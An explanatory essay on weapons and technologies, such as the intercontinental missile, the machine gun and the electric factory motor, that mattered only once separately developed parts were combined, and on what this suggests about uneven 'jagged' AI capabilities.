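# Weapons and technologies that became decisive only when separately developed parts were combined, and what they suggest about uneven AI capabilities

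## Weapons as combinations of parts

An intercontinental ballistic missile is a rocket that carries a nuclear warhead to a target thousands of miles away in about half an hour. Richard Hundley's *Past Revolutions, Future Transformations* (1999), a RAND study for the Pentagon's research agency, describes it as a combination of three technologies: a long-range ballistic missile, a lightweight fusion warhead (a hydrogen bomb), and accurate inertial guidance, which steers by measuring the rocket's own motion, without any outside signal. None of the three would have done much alone. A rocket of that range with an ordinary explosive charge is very expensive and can destroy only a few buildings. Without the rocket, the warhead had to go by bomber, which takes hours and which the other side can try to shoot down. A guidance unit does no damage by itself. Together they gave their owners what Hundley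 calls a "virtually unstoppable" ability to destroy cities in an opponent's homeland.

Several other weapons that changed twentieth-century warfare were also combinations of parts. The aircraft carrier depended on aircraft, flight-deck procedures, radar and supply at sea. The German armoured attack of 1940 depended on tanks, two-way radios and dive bombers. Engineers and officers had developed these parts separately, often for other purposes, and the parts had a large effect only once they were combined.

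A *component* is a technology or practice that people can develop and judge by itself, such as a rocket, a warhead, a radar set or a way of organising a fleet. A *combined system* is a set of components that together do something in the field that none of them does alone. The boundary between the two is partly a matter of choice, since a rocket is itself an assembly of engines, tanks and pumps, and at a fine enough scale every weapon is a combination. To avoid including every weapon, this report counts something as a component only if it was developed separately. A warhead counts because it has its own laboratories and trials, and it can succeed while the rocket fails.

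*Decisive* means able to defeat or deter an opponent who relies on the previous way of fighting. A weapon is decisive only against a particular opponent and for a particular purpose. The intercontinental missile was decisive in deterring attack by a state that counted on distance and air defences to protect its cities. The United States had hundreds of these missiles during most of its war in Vietnam but still lost the war.

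### Two definitions of a revolution

Military writers call a change on this scale a revolution in military affairs. Hundley defines it as a profound shift in the accepted way of fighting that makes one or more "core competencies" of a dominant force obsolete or irrelevant, creates a new core competency in a new dimension of warfare, or does both. A core competency is a basic skill that a force's other abilities depend on. Between the world wars, for example, the American battle fleet was skilled at landing shells accurately at twenty miles or more. Hundley uses "dimension" to mean the arena where fighting happens: land, sea, air, the undersea, the combatants' homelands, and perhaps space and computer networks.

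| Case | Skill affected | Who held it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Longbow | Knights' hand-to-hand fighting on horseback (obsolete) | French armoured cavalry |
| Machine gun | Manoeuvring massed infantry in the open (obsolete) | All armies that fought this way |
| Blitzkrieg | Static defence of prepared positions (irrelevant) | French army |
| Carrier warfare | Accurate long-range naval gunfire (obsolete) | American and British battleship fleets |
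| Intercontinental missile | Long-range, accurate delivery of high-yield nuclear weapons (new) | Nobody before |

In *Cavalry to Computer*, the defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich (1994) writes that a military revolution occurs when new technologies, applied in a significant number of military systems, combine with new operational concepts and organisational changes to fundamentally alter the character of conflict. Military effectiveness rises dramatically as a result, often tenfold or more. He lists four elements (technological change, systems development, operational innovation and organisational adaptation) and holds that all four are necessary and none is sufficient alone. He counts as many as ten such revolutions since the fourteenth century.

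Krepinevich also explains why he calls changes that may take decades "revolutions." He compares them to water, which cools gradually but turns to ice at one temperature. He argues that technical and military innovations accumulate until, at some critical point, the old measures of military strength stop working and armed forces must adapt quickly or fall behind.

Hundley calls the two definitions logically similar but prefers his own because it centres on the leading force's skills. They still classify some cases differently. Hundley counts the American habit of shooting from behind cover during the Revolutionary War as a revolution in military affairs, though it involved no new weapon. Krepinevich would have to exclude it because he considers technological change a necessary element. The example is shaky, since Washington's army spent much of that war learning to fight in line.

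Krepinevich includes combination in his definition of a military revolution, so no historical case could count as a revolution without a combination. Hundley defines a revolution by its effect on people's skills, which leaves open whether one invention caused it or several. Testing whether decisive weapons tend to be combinations requires a definition like Hundley's, because under Krepinevich's the answer could never be no.

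### From a technology to a way of fighting

Hundley sets out the route from invention to revolution as a chain of separate innovations:

1. A new technology, or several, makes possible devices that nobody could build or had thought of before.
2. A new device based on it does something that was not previously doable.
3. A new system based on the device performs a military function dramatically better or differently, or performs a new one.
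4. A new operational concept describes how to use the system in some type of military situation.
5. A new doctrine and force structure follow. Doctrine is an armed force's agreed way of using its equipment; force structure is the set of units it organises for the purpose.

Hundley argues that each step requires an unsolved military problem that gives people a reason to take it. Without one, technologies tend not to lead to revolutions. The steps can happen out of order. Airmen developed the concept of strategic bombardment, which meant winning a war by bombing the enemy's homeland, in the 1920s and 1930s, when their aircraft and bombs were too weak to do it. In Hundley's judgement, the revolution came only with nuclear weapons, intercontinental bombers and missiles, between the 1940s and the 1960s. The process can also fail at any step. Hundley thinks there are probably as many failed revolutions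 as successful ones, though he gives no count.

The machine gun shows that a chain of developments can stall even after the hardware is finished. By Hundley's account, inventors had essentially completed the main technical work by the 1870s, but the gun did not transform a European war until some forty years later. The French had working early machine guns in 1870, during the Franco-Prussian War, but put them in the wrong place. They mounted the guns on artillery carriages and placed them with the field guns, where the Prussian artillery outranged them and destroyed them before they could fire.

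British colonial forces found a better way to use machine guns, firing them directly at attacking infantry. In 1879 a British force with four Gatling guns defeated the Zulu army at Ulundi. A few months earlier, at Isandlwana, the same army had almost annihilated a British column that had no Gatling guns. This comparison somewhat overstates the guns' effect, because the force at Ulundi was also larger and fought in a closed square. At Omdurman in the Sudan in 1898, about 11,000 of the British army's opponents died, and 48 on the British side. Hundley, drawing on John Ellis's history of the machine gun, gives most of the credit to six Maxim guns.

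By the 1880s the British had the device, the system and the operational concept, but they did not reorganise the regular army around the machine gun. Officers associated it with colonial expeditions and thought it unfit for war between Europeans. Russian and Japanese troops used machine guns effectively against each other in 1904 and 1905, and German observers learned from this. In September 1914, German gunners in dug-in positions stopped the Allied advance at the river Aisne.

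Hundley claims that technology-driven revolutions usually come from combinations of technologies rather than single ones, which bears on all the later cases. His evidence for "usually" is thin, since he cites the missile and the blitzkrieg but does not tabulate the rest. Two of the five cases in his table, the longbow and the machine gun, look much more like single inventions. The claim may well be true of the twentieth century and weaker before it, when there were fewer separate technologies to combine.

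Hundley makes the stronger claim that all successful technology-driven revolutions appear to have three components: technology, doctrine and organisation. This holds even for the longbow, where the bow itself was the simplest part. Krepinevich describes how England built up a pool of trained archers over decades of war with the Scots and Welsh, and how English commanders then worked out how to use them together with dismounted men-at-arms.

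Doctrine and organisation are components in the same sense as a rocket or a warhead, because they can be missing when everything else is in place. Every weapon that wins a battle has users and a plan, so the evidence comes from armies that had the equipment and got little from it. The French of 1870 lacked a sound concept for the machine gun, and the regular British army could have borrowed one from its own colonial troops but did not want it. Neither army needed a further invention to fill the gap. A survey of the hardware alone will therefore misjudge how close a combined system is.

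### The part that lags

Hundley's chain shows that a combination can fail at any link. The historian of technology Thomas Hughes, in his work on the early electric power industry, supplied a term the chain lacks, *reverse salient*, for the link that is currently holding up all the others. He explained the phrase in *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, a 1985 interview in American Heritage. A college teacher had described the battle of Verdun in the First World War, where the Germans pushed a bulge into an otherwise even French line and the French concentrated on correcting it. Hughes saw inventors doing the same thing with machines. Thomas Edison set out to build a whole lighting system, but the filaments in his lamps did not last, and the system could not develop until he dealt with them.

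Once lamps worked and customers wanted them, the lag shifted to transmission. Edison's system supplied direct current at 110 volts, which companies could not send economically for more than about a mile because longer lines needed thick, prohibitively expensive copper conductors. Edison tried different wiring and generator arrangements, but none removed the problem. The remedy was alternating current, which required a different kind of system. A reverse salient can therefore end when somebody improves the lagging component or changes the design so that the component no longer matters.

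Hughes preferred "reverse salient" to "bottleneck", which he found too rigid and simple. A front line moves forward in some places and back in others, and a section lags only relative to the rest. He said that someone looking at a single point through a microscope would see no problem.

The magnetic compass became a weak point on warships because the technology around it improved. *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (Hughes, 1991) describes how the compass worked well on wooden ships until shipbuilders switched to iron hulls and installed electric motors, both of which disturbed the needle. Meanwhile, better guns and gunpowder increased firing ranges, which magnified the gunnery errors caused by a false reading. By the eve of the First World War, several inventors, including Elmer Sperry, had introduced the gyrocompass, which depends on the earth's rotation and is unaffected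 by magnetic fields.

Hughes counted utility managers, investment banks, regulators and public opinion as components of an electric power system, along with turbines and high-voltage lines. His best example is London early in the twentieth century, which had 65 electrical utilities, 49 types of supply system and 10 frequencies, while Chicago ran on one consolidated network at low cost. British engineers were as good as those elsewhere and could buy the same equipment, but a series of acts of Parliament, beginning in 1882, tied electricity supply to local government boundaries, some of them medieval. Hughes does not apply the phrase "reverse salient" to London, but it fits, and the lagging component was an institution, as it was in the British army's trouble with the machine gun.

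Weapons engineers seem to have worked the same way. In the 1985 interview, Hughes mentioned a friend who was writing a history of missile development and found the concept useful. The friend reported that the engineers looked over the whole missile for areas that had fallen behind the rest.

### Jagged capability

An AI system has *jagged capability* when it performs far above human level at some tasks and below it at others that look about equally difficult. The image comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023), a field experiment on how AI affects the speed and quality of professional work, first released as a working paper and published in *Organization Science* in 2026. The frontier is the boundary between what AI can and cannot do. According to a summary by MIT Sloan, people who relied on AI for a task outside the boundary did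 19 percentage points worse on average, and even highly skilled workers could not readily see where the boundary was. Ethan Mollick, one of the co-authors, later explained in *The Shape of AI*, on One Useful Thing, that the group wanted a term for strengths and weaknesses that do not match human intuitions about difficulty. His examples, from around the end of 2025, were systems that excelled at medical diagnosis and hard mathematics but did badly at simple visual puzzles or at running a vending machine.

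Mollick also connects jaggedness to Hughes's idea of reverse salients. He argues that a single weakness can make it look as though AI will never manage some kind of work, and that when a laboratory treats that weakness as a reverse salient and fixes it, the whole system can jump forward. His example is slide presentations. Language models had been able to pick out a report's main points for more than a year, but their slides stayed dull because they had to build them by writing code. Then Google released a much better image generator, and Google's software could draw each slide as a picture.

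Mollick was writing about office work, not weapons, but people compare his account to the missile because the two are similar. A long-range rocket without a light warhead was impressive but had limited military use, and anyone who judged it by that use would have misread what was coming. An AI system that is very good at some tasks and very bad at others might likewise have strengths that matter little until a lagging component improves. Mollick's candidates for that component include memory, learning on the job and the ability to act in the physical world. He expects little warning before one of these limits is overcome.

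## When a part is ready and how long it waits

To compare how long finished components waited for the rest of a system, a historian has to fix a few dates. The *ready date* of a component is the year it worked reliably enough to serve in the combined system, which is usually some years after its first demonstration. The *arrival date* is the year the combined system was first in service in usable numbers. Write r(i) for the ready date of component i, T for the arrival date, and f for the year of the first specific, documented forecast of the system. Then:

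- The *wait* of component i is T − r(i).
- The *integration lag* is T − max r(i), where max r(i) is the ready date of the last component.
- The *warning time* is T − f.

Suppose a system needs three components, which are ready in 1940, 1948 and 1952, and it enters service in 1955. The components wait 15, 7 and 3 years, and the integration lag is the shortest wait, 3 years. The oldest component waits 12 years for the last one to be ready and 3 more for the system to enter service. If someone described the system in print in 1945, the warning time is 10 years.

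The integration lag depends heavily on which components are listed. A list that includes doctrine and organisation tends to give a shorter lag than a list of hardware alone, because the last part an army lacked became ready shortly before the system arrived. Either list is defensible, but comparing a thirty-year lag for one weapon with a three-year lag for another means little if the lists differ.

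### Four ways to date a machine gun

Writers date a weapon from its first demonstration, its first reliable use, its mass production or its proof in battle. The ready date defined above is the date of first reliable use. Proof in battle settles arguments. As Hundley observes, people often doubt the military value of a new way of fighting until a battle proves it. But that date depends on politics as well as engineering, because it requires a battle.

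Richard Gatling patented his hand-cranked gun with rotating barrels in 1862. Hundley gives two dates for the finished technology, the 1870s and 1885, when several firms were marketing a workable gun. He does not explain the difference, but the dates probably refer to different generations of weapon, since Hiram Maxim built a gun in the mid-1880s that used its own recoil to reload. The 1885 date is also the closest Hundley comes to dating mass production.

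The end of the wait is just as uncertain. It could be Ulundi in 1879, the start of the Russo-Japanese War in 1904 or, according to Hundley, the Aisne in September 1914. The table lists the wait in years for each pair of dates.

| Start of the wait | To Ulundi, 1879 | To the Russo-Japanese War, 1904 | To the Aisne, 1914 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gatling's patent, 1862 | 17 | 42 | 52 |
| Main technology complete, 1870s | 0 to 9 | 25 to 34 | 35 to 44 |
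| First decisive use, 1879 | 0 | 25 | 35 |
| Several firms selling workable guns, 1885 | −6 | 19 | 29 |

The wait for the same weapon ranges from zero to 52 years, depending on the starting date and battle chosen. (The negative figure appears because the guns of 1879 and 1885 were different.) The choice of battle matters more than the starting date. Moving from Ulundi to the Aisne adds 35 years, while the starting dates differ by at most 23. Hundley's "some 40 years" runs from complete technology to proof in battle between European armies, which is close to the longest defensible answer.

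If arrival means service in usable numbers, the combined system arrived in Europe a little before the Aisne. The German army began adding machine guns to its forces after its observers came home from the Russo-Japanese War, so the system arrived at some point between 1905 and 1914. The wait from the 1870s was therefore roughly 25 to 45 years.

The warning time depends on how specific a forecast must be to count. Gatling wrote that a gun that let one man do the battle duty of a hundred would largely remove the need for large armies. Dynomight's *Maybe there's a pattern here?* dates the remark to 1861, but it comes from an 1877 letter in which Gatling recalled his thinking in 1861. He was right that rate of fire would matter but wrong about the size of armies, and he did not predict that infantry would be unable to cross open ground. Jan Bloch predicted this in his forecast of trench war, published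 in 1898, which gives a warning time of 16 years for the Aisne in 1914.

### What Europe lacked

A shortage of machine guns explains little of the delay. Hundley gives no production figures, but several firms had the guns for sale by 1885, and an army with money could have bought them. Armies still had few in 1914, when a British battalion of about a thousand men went to war with two. That seems to reflect how few the army had asked for, since British factories multiplied their output within a few years once it wanted more.

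Entrenchment looks more promising, because Hundley takes the fighting on the Aisne as the start of trench warfare. Trenches let machine gunners survive the kind of artillery fire that had destroyed the French guns in 1870. But digging in needed no new invention, since soldiers had fought from trenches around Petersburg, Virginia, in 1864 and 1865, when Gatling's gun was two or three years old. Riflemen and artillery also did much of the killing on the Aisne, so the date is a better marker for the defence as a whole than for the machine gun alone.

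The lack of a method explains much more. In Hundley's account, no leading European-style army except the British found a workable way to use the guns before 1900. The lack of a method cannot explain the British case, because British colonial troops had one by the 1880s.

The remaining possible explanation is the lack of a suitable opponent. European armies massed their infantry in the open, but no two western European powers fought each other between 1871 and 1914. The gun was less useful against enemies who did not mass in the open. George Custer's cavalry regiment had four Gatling guns in 1876, but he left them behind on the campaign that ended at the Little Bighorn because he thought they had no tactical value.

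The Russo-Japanese War is the best evidence that the lack of a serious war held the machine gun back. In about nineteen months, both armies learned to use the guns effectively, which suggests that armies work out the method quickly once they have a serious war to learn from. But a war was not always enough. The French had both a war and early machine guns in 1870 and learned nothing useful in time. British officers observed the fighting of 1904 and 1905, yet many British and French generals doubted the gun's value in a European war until September 1914.

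The integration lag depends on which of these answers is used. If the gun is the only component, the lag to 1914 is 35 to 44 years. Adding the British method of 1879 makes it 35 years. Adding a European regular army willing to adopt that method, which means the German army after 1905, reduces it to nine years or less.

### The electric motor

The electric motor took about as long to change how American factories worked as the machine gun took to change how armies fought, even though factory owners can try a new machine on any working day. The machine gun's delay may therefore not be a special case caused by soldiers having few chances to try a new weapon on a serious enemy.

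In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reports that the whole network turned from morning to night, no matter how many machines were in use, and that a broken shaft could stop an entire room. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order the work required.

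Manufacturers probably first used an electric motor to drive machinery in 1883, and Frank Sprague brought out the first reliable motors of more than one horsepower in 1885. At first, owners simply replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. In textile mills, one large motor might drive over a thousand looms. In the 1890s, some factories moved to *group drive*, in which each of several motors turned a short shaft for a cluster of machines. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting. *Unit drive*, which an account from 1895 called "the extreme view", eliminated the shafts by putting a separate motor on every machine.

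The Stanford economic historian Paul David (1990) made the slow spread of electric motors famous by comparing it with that of the computer. He pointed out that 1900 was as long after Edison's lamp of 1879 as 1990 was after the first memory chips of 1969. According to Devine, electric motors supplied under 5 percent of factory drive capacity in 1899, 25 percent in 1909, just over 53 percent in 1919 and about 78 percent in 1929. Homes were no quicker to adopt electricity. Pethokoukis (2023), in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, reports from David's article that only 3 percent of them had electric lighting at the turn of the century.

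These percentages overstate how far factories had changed, because they count a motor turning an old line shaft the same as one driving a single lathe. Nobody collected comprehensive data on which arrangement factories used. Devine infers from engineers' debates, the design of machine tools and the growth of electric utilities that unit drive, with a separate motor for each machine, became the most common arrangement only after the First World War. If the motor was ready in 1885 and the rebuilt factory arrived in the 1920s, the wait was 35 to 44 years, which happens to match the machine gun's. Counting from 1892, when Westinghouse began selling the cheaper and simpler alternating-current motor, shortens the wait by seven years.

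### Why factories took so long

Some of the parts were missing in 1885. Toolmakers had always built machines to run from a pulley, and even in 1901 they did not generally make them for direct connection to a motor. By 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted 30 percent of their products for this, and one engineer was asking for "a complete re-design" of machine tools. The alternating-current motor also ran at a nearly fixed speed, which made it unsuitable for machines that had to change speed between jobs.

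Cheap electricity from outside the factory came later still. Manufacturers bought the power for 36 percent of their motor capacity in 1909 and 57 percent in 1919. David and Wright (1999) argue in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that electrification gained real momentum only after 1914 to 1917, when utilities' rates fell substantially after adjusting for inflation. If cheap utility power was the last component, it was in use for about ten years at most before the parts were successfully combined, compared with around forty years for the motor.

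The missing method was the layout of the factory. Coal and electricity for driving machines made up only 0.5 to 3 percent of a product's cost, so even a large saving in power hardly mattered. The gain came from removing the shafts, which let owners place machines in the order of the work, run overhead cranes anywhere in the building and stop one machine without stopping the others. By 1901 manufacturers were reporting 20 or 30 percent more output, sometimes more, from the same floor space, machinery and workers. These reports came from enthusiasts at engineering meetings, and disappointed firms had less reason to speak up. Unit drive also needed five to seven times the motor capacity of group drive, and somebody had to design each new factory around it. David thought this required building up "a cadre of experienced factory architects and electrical engineers", which took time and many separate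 projects.

David argues that the delay occurred mainly because replacing a plant that still worked was unprofitable. Devine found that utilities had more success selling power to firms putting up new buildings than to firms that already had their own generators. In the 1920s, when investment conditions were good, many firms built new plants and could lay them out for separate motors from the start.

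David and Wright connect this to a jump in productivity. For about three decades, American manufacturing output had grown less than 1 percent a year faster than the labour and capital that went into it. Between 1919 and 1929 the gap was more than 5 percent a year, and it widened in 13 of 14 major industry groups. They credit changes in the labour market as well as the motor. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 percent higher in real terms than a decade earlier, which gave employers a reason to use labour better.

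Later economic historians have been more critical of the idea. Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, compared electricity use in manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan and found that its spread did not generally raise productivity. If the motor were enough to cause a surge, the other four countries should show one too. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2019), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, re-estimated American productivity growth from 1899 to 1941 and found it lower than John Kendrick's 1961 figures, on which David and Wright relied. In the working-paper version, they also rejected the claim that four "great inventions", including electricity, were the main cause of that growth.

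These objections considerably weaken the case that the motor explains national growth, but they cast much less doubt on the dates. Motors still went from under 5 percent of factory drive to more than half in twenty years, and owners still rebuilt their factories decades after Sprague's motor went on sale. The objections do cast doubt on how much the rebuilding was worth, and therefore on whether the owners who put it off were making a mistake.

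The factories of 1900 lacked a part, a method and an occasion, whereas European armies after 1885 had the part but lacked the other two. The cause of a wait affects how much an outsider could have known at the time. Anyone with a lathe catalogue in 1901 could have seen that the machines were not built for motors. A missing method is harder to notice, because an army without a good way to use its guns may conclude that the guns are poor. The best clue is another user getting far more from the same equipment, as the British did in Africa. A missing occasion leaves an outsider almost nothing to inspect. In 1913 the German army had its machine guns, and its observers had reported how to use them, but studying the guns would not have shown that the war was a year away.

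## The hydrogen bomb and the long-range missile, 1945 to 1959

Within hours of the attack on Hiroshima, some senior American officers were looking ahead to missiles that could deliver atomic bombs, according to *The United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile* (Gainor, 2011). They knew about the V-2, a German rocket that carried a one-tonne warhead about 320 kilometres and that no defence could stop after launch. Yet the first American intercontinental missile went on alert only in 1959. The lack of an occasion helps to explain the machine gun's delay, but it cannot explain this one, because the United States had an obvious opponent from about 1947. Historians disagree about whether the missile was delayed because engineers lacked the necessary parts or because the Air Force was unwilling to pursue it.

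| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| September 1944 | Germany begins firing V-2s at Paris and London |
| July and August 1945 | The United States tests the fission bomb, then drops two on Japan |
| 1947 | The Americans cancel MX-774, their first long-range rocket project |
| 23 January 1951 | The Air Force signs the contract that leads to Atlas |
| 1 November 1952 | "Mike", the first full-scale thermonuclear test |
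| 10 February 1954 | John von Neumann's Tea Pot Committee reports |
| March to May 1954 | The Castle tests of solid-fuelled thermonuclear bombs |
| 21 August 1957 | First successful long-range flight of the Soviet R-7 |
| 17 December 1957 | First successful Atlas launch |
| 31 October 1959 | First nuclear-armed Atlas on alert, in California |

### Sizing a missile for a fission bomb

In 1946 the Army Air Forces, which became the US Air Force the next year, hired the aircraft company Convair to study long-range rockets under the name MX-774. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Air Force Got the ICBM* describes three designs: "Teetotaler", which used no alcohol fuel; "Old-Fashioned", which looked like the V-2; and "Manhattan", which would carry the atomic bomb. When budgets fell in 1947, the service cancelled the project and kept Snark, a winged missile that was in effect a pilotless jet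 aircraft. Convair flew three test rockets in 1948 with leftover contract money, and all three failed soon after liftoff.

Convair carried on at its own expense. Neufeld (1990), who wrote the Air Force's official history, describes Convair's work on pressurised tanks, steering by changing the direction of thrust, and a warhead that would separate from the rocket before re-entering the atmosphere. In *Notes on Long Range Missile Design* (1949), Convair's engineers argued that rockets suited long-range bombardment better than any other engine. Meanwhile the Air Force had asked RAND, its research organisation, to follow the field and report when long-range rockets looked feasible. In December 1950, RAND's analysts reported that they did. Some officers found the analysts' conclusions "highly theoretical" and turned to Convair for an engineering study.

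Convair received $500,000 for the first phase of the new contract, which lasted six months. The company had to define a missile that could carry an 8,000-pound atomic warhead 5,000 nautical miles with a *circular error probable* (CEP) of 1,500 feet, meaning that half the shots would land within 1,500 feet of the target.

Those numbers led to a very large rocket. In 1952 an Air Force colonel presented Convair's design, which was 160 feet high and had five engines to carry a 4,500-pound bomb. Lifting 7,000 pounds would take seven engines. Tracking stations between the launch site and the target were to steer it by radio, but nobody had a computer good enough for the job or an agreed way to stop the warhead burning up on re-entry. General Bernard Schriever, who later ran the Atlas programme, told Congress that a missile built to the ideas of 1951 would have weighed a million pounds. The Atlas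 that flew weighed a quarter of that and had three engines.

### What the lighter warhead changed

A fission bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy atoms such as uranium or plutonium. A thermonuclear bomb, or hydrogen bomb, uses a fission explosion to fuse hydrogen atoms, which can release hundreds of times as much energy. The Mike device exploded with the force of 10.4 million tons of TNT, more than 800 times the Hiroshima bomb according to Gainor. It weighed 82 tons, too much for any rocket to lift, because its liquid hydrogen fuel had to be refrigerated, but physicists were already working on designs with solid fusion fuel.

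In March 1953 Edward Teller and John von Neumann told the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board that by 1960 a bomb weighing less than a ton could yield one megaton, the force of a million tons of TNT. Schriever, then a colonel, was at the meeting to talk about a bomber. In May he went to Princeton to hear the forecast again from von Neumann, and he told Trevor Gardner, the Air Force secretary's assistant for research, about it. Gardner made the same trip twelve days later.

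That October Gardner set up a committee of eleven scientists and engineers under von Neumann, code-named Tea Pot, to review the Air Force's long-range missiles. The committee reported on 10 February 1954 that Atlas might need to carry only 1,500 pounds and that its required CEP could grow from 1,500 feet to two or three nautical miles. It expected a missile in service within six to eight years if the Air Force put a new organisation in charge. Two days earlier Bruno Augenstein, a physicist at RAND, had published a study with similar conclusions.

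Other advisers had already begun to loosen the requirements:

| Date | Who set or proposed the requirement | Payload | CEP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 1951 | Air Force contract with Convair | 8,000 lb | 1,500 feet |
| December 1952 | Scientific Advisory Board group under Clark Millikan | 3,000 lb | 1 mile |
| 8 February 1954 | Augenstein, RAND | 1,500 lb | 3,000 feet |
| 10 February 1954 | Tea Pot Committee | 1,500 lb | 2 to 3 nautical miles |

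The accuracy figure that Gainor gives for Augenstein's report looks odd beside the committee's. The two differ by a factor of four or more, although Augenstein had briefed the committee in December.

The physics behind the change is a public rule of thumb. An explosion's energy spreads through a volume, and volume grows with the cube of the radius. The distance R at which a blast reaches a given pressure therefore grows with the cube root of the yield Y:

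R₂ / R₁ = (Y₂ / Y₁)^(1/3)

One megaton was about fifty times the yield of the fission warhead first planned for Atlas, which was therefore roughly 20 kilotons. Blast radius grows with the cube root of yield, so a fiftyfold increase in yield multiplies it by 3.7. The Air Force could have loosened the CEP from 1,500 feet to about 5,500 feet, or 0.9 nautical miles, and kept the same ratio between miss distance and blast radius. The figure from Millikan's group, one mile, was very close to this.

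The Tea Pot Committee went much further. It allowed misses of two to three nautical miles, eight to twelve times the old figure. For the blast radius to grow that much, the yield would have to rise between 530 and 1,800 times, which no 1,500-pound warhead could achieve. The committee must also have accepted a lower standard for what counted as a hit.

The old standard had been very strict for an attack on a city. A pressure of five pounds per square inch above normal destroys most houses. With a burst at the best height, a 20-kiloton bomb produces it out to about 1.0 nautical mile and a one-megaton bomb out to about 3.8. If misses scatter evenly around the target in the usual bell-curve way, the chance that the target lies inside that circle is 1 − 2^(−(R/CEP)²). The results are:

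| Warhead | CEP of 1,500 feet | CEP of 2 nautical miles | CEP of 3 nautical miles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 kilotons | over 99% | 17% | 8% |
| 1 megaton | over 99% | 92% | 68% |

A missile as inaccurate as the committee was prepared to accept would have failed to destroy a city most of the time with a fission warhead, but would usually have succeeded with a one-megaton warhead. Time's *Missiles Away*, published in early 1956, went further and called a CEP of five miles "good enough". By the same arithmetic, a one-megaton warhead at that accuracy would have the target within its destructive radius only about 42 percent of the time, although Time was also counting on radioactive fallout downwind.

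The lighter warhead also allowed a smaller rocket. For a given range and engine, a rocket's launch weight is roughly proportional to the weight it carries, because each extra pound of payload needs fuel to lift it, more fuel to lift that fuel, and bigger tanks for all of it. Atlas as flown weighed about 250,000 pounds and carried about 3,000, a ratio of roughly 80 to 1. At that ratio, the 8,000-pound warhead of 1951 would have needed a rocket of some 650,000 pounds, not counting the added weight of a heat shield. Augenstein estimated that the new warhead would cut the size of the missile by forty percent.

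The looser accuracy requirement also made re-entry easier. In September 1952 the Air Force and the aircraft industry learned that H. Julian Allen, an engineer at the government's aeronautics laboratory in California, had found a surprising answer to the heating problem. A blunt nose survives better than a sharp one because it pushes a strong shock wave ahead of it, which carries most of the heat off into the air. But a blunt body slows down early and falls the last stretch slowly, so wind has longer to push it off course. The 1951 contract had called for at least six times the speed of sound over the target. With a CEP of miles allowed, the wind mattered much less.

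Even guidance turned out to be negotiable. Hundley names inertial guidance as one of the missile's three technologies, but the first Atlas model in service took its steering commands by radio from a computer on the ground, which could be as heavy as its builders liked. Fully inertial guidance came later, with the Atlas E. In the flight tests of 1959 the radio-guided missile also did considerably better than the one nautical mile its engineers expected, according to Neufeld. Atlas could therefore have met a requirement much closer to Millikan's than to von Neumann's. The looser figure mattered most in 1954, when it let cautious people agree to start. (Later gains in accuracy gave these missiles a different use altogether.)

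The Castle tests began on 1 March 1954, when a solid-fuelled device exploded with nearly three times its predicted force and contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and its crew. By May the series had confirmed that thermonuclear bombs did not need refrigeration. On 19 March, while the tests were still under way, Air Force Secretary Harold Talbott ordered the service to go ahead with Gardner's plan for Atlas, at a cost of $1.5 billion over five years. The estimate for Atlas in the 1953 budget year had been about $3 million.

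### The Soviet route

Soviet engineers had the same problem of a heavy warhead, and they built a rocket big enough to carry it. In late 1953 officials asked Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, how much the next model would weigh. He recalled in his memoirs that his estimate determined the size of the R-7, and that the bomb he had in mind was never built. The R-7 weighed about 280 tonnes at launch and could carry more than five tonnes, while Atlas weighed about 118 tonnes and could carry less than one and a half.

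The larger rocket, the Soviet R-7, flew before the American Atlas. In August 1957 an R-7 travelled some 6,000 kilometres, though its dummy warhead broke up on re-entry, and in October another put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. Atlas did not fly its full range until November 1958. But the R-7 was a poor weapon. Gainor calls it much harder and more expensive to launch than Atlas, and the Soviet Union built only a handful of launch pads for it. Both missiles entered service in 1959. By the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States had well over a hundred intercontinental missiles. The Soviet Union had a few dozen, most of them a later type that was smaller than the R-7.

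A light warhead was therefore not strictly necessary. A country could either shrink the bomb or enlarge the rocket, much as electrical engineers could have improved direct current or abandoned it. Enlarging the rocket gave a country about a year's lead in testing and a superb space launcher, but shrinking the bomb produced a weapon that a country could afford in large numbers.

How long the parts waited to be combined depends on what counts as ready. Atlas entered service fifteen years after the V-2 and fourteen years after the fission bomb. But the V-2 had less than a twentieth of Atlas's range, and the bombs of 1945 weighed nearly five tons, so neither was ready for an intercontinental missile. Counting from the Castle tests of 1954, which proved the type of warhead, the wait was five years. The W49, the warhead Atlas carried, only entered the stockpile in 1958, and the rocket, its radio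 guidance and its re-entry body became usable in 1958 or 1959. Measured from then, the integration lag was about a year. Only the early parts had matured separately. After 1954 the Americans designed the parts for one another and built them at the same time, so the lag was short largely because of planning.

Atlas got one of those early parts, its engines, from a rival program. North American Aviation had developed them for Navaho, a winged missile with a rocket booster. The Air Force ended Navaho in 1958 without putting it into service.

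### Forecasts and denials

Arthur C. Clarke, a young British radar officer who later became a novelist, described the combined system in a 1946 essay in the *Royal Air Force Quarterly*, "The Rocket and the Future of Warfare". He argued that once long-range rockets carried atomic warheads, armed forces could no longer defend their countries and could only promise to destroy the attacker. This was the logic of deterrence, set out thirteen years before the first Atlas missile went on alert. Clarke did not explain how to make the bomb light enough or the rocket accurate enough.

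Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, told a Senate committee in December 1945 that nobody knew how to fire a rocket 3,000 miles with an atomic bomb and land it precisely on a chosen city. He was confident that this would not happen for a very long time, and said, "I think we can leave that out of our thinking." He was still doubtful in his book *Modern Arms and Free Men* (1949), by then largely because of cost. He argued that atomic bombs were too scarce and expensive to trust to an unreliable missile that might miss.

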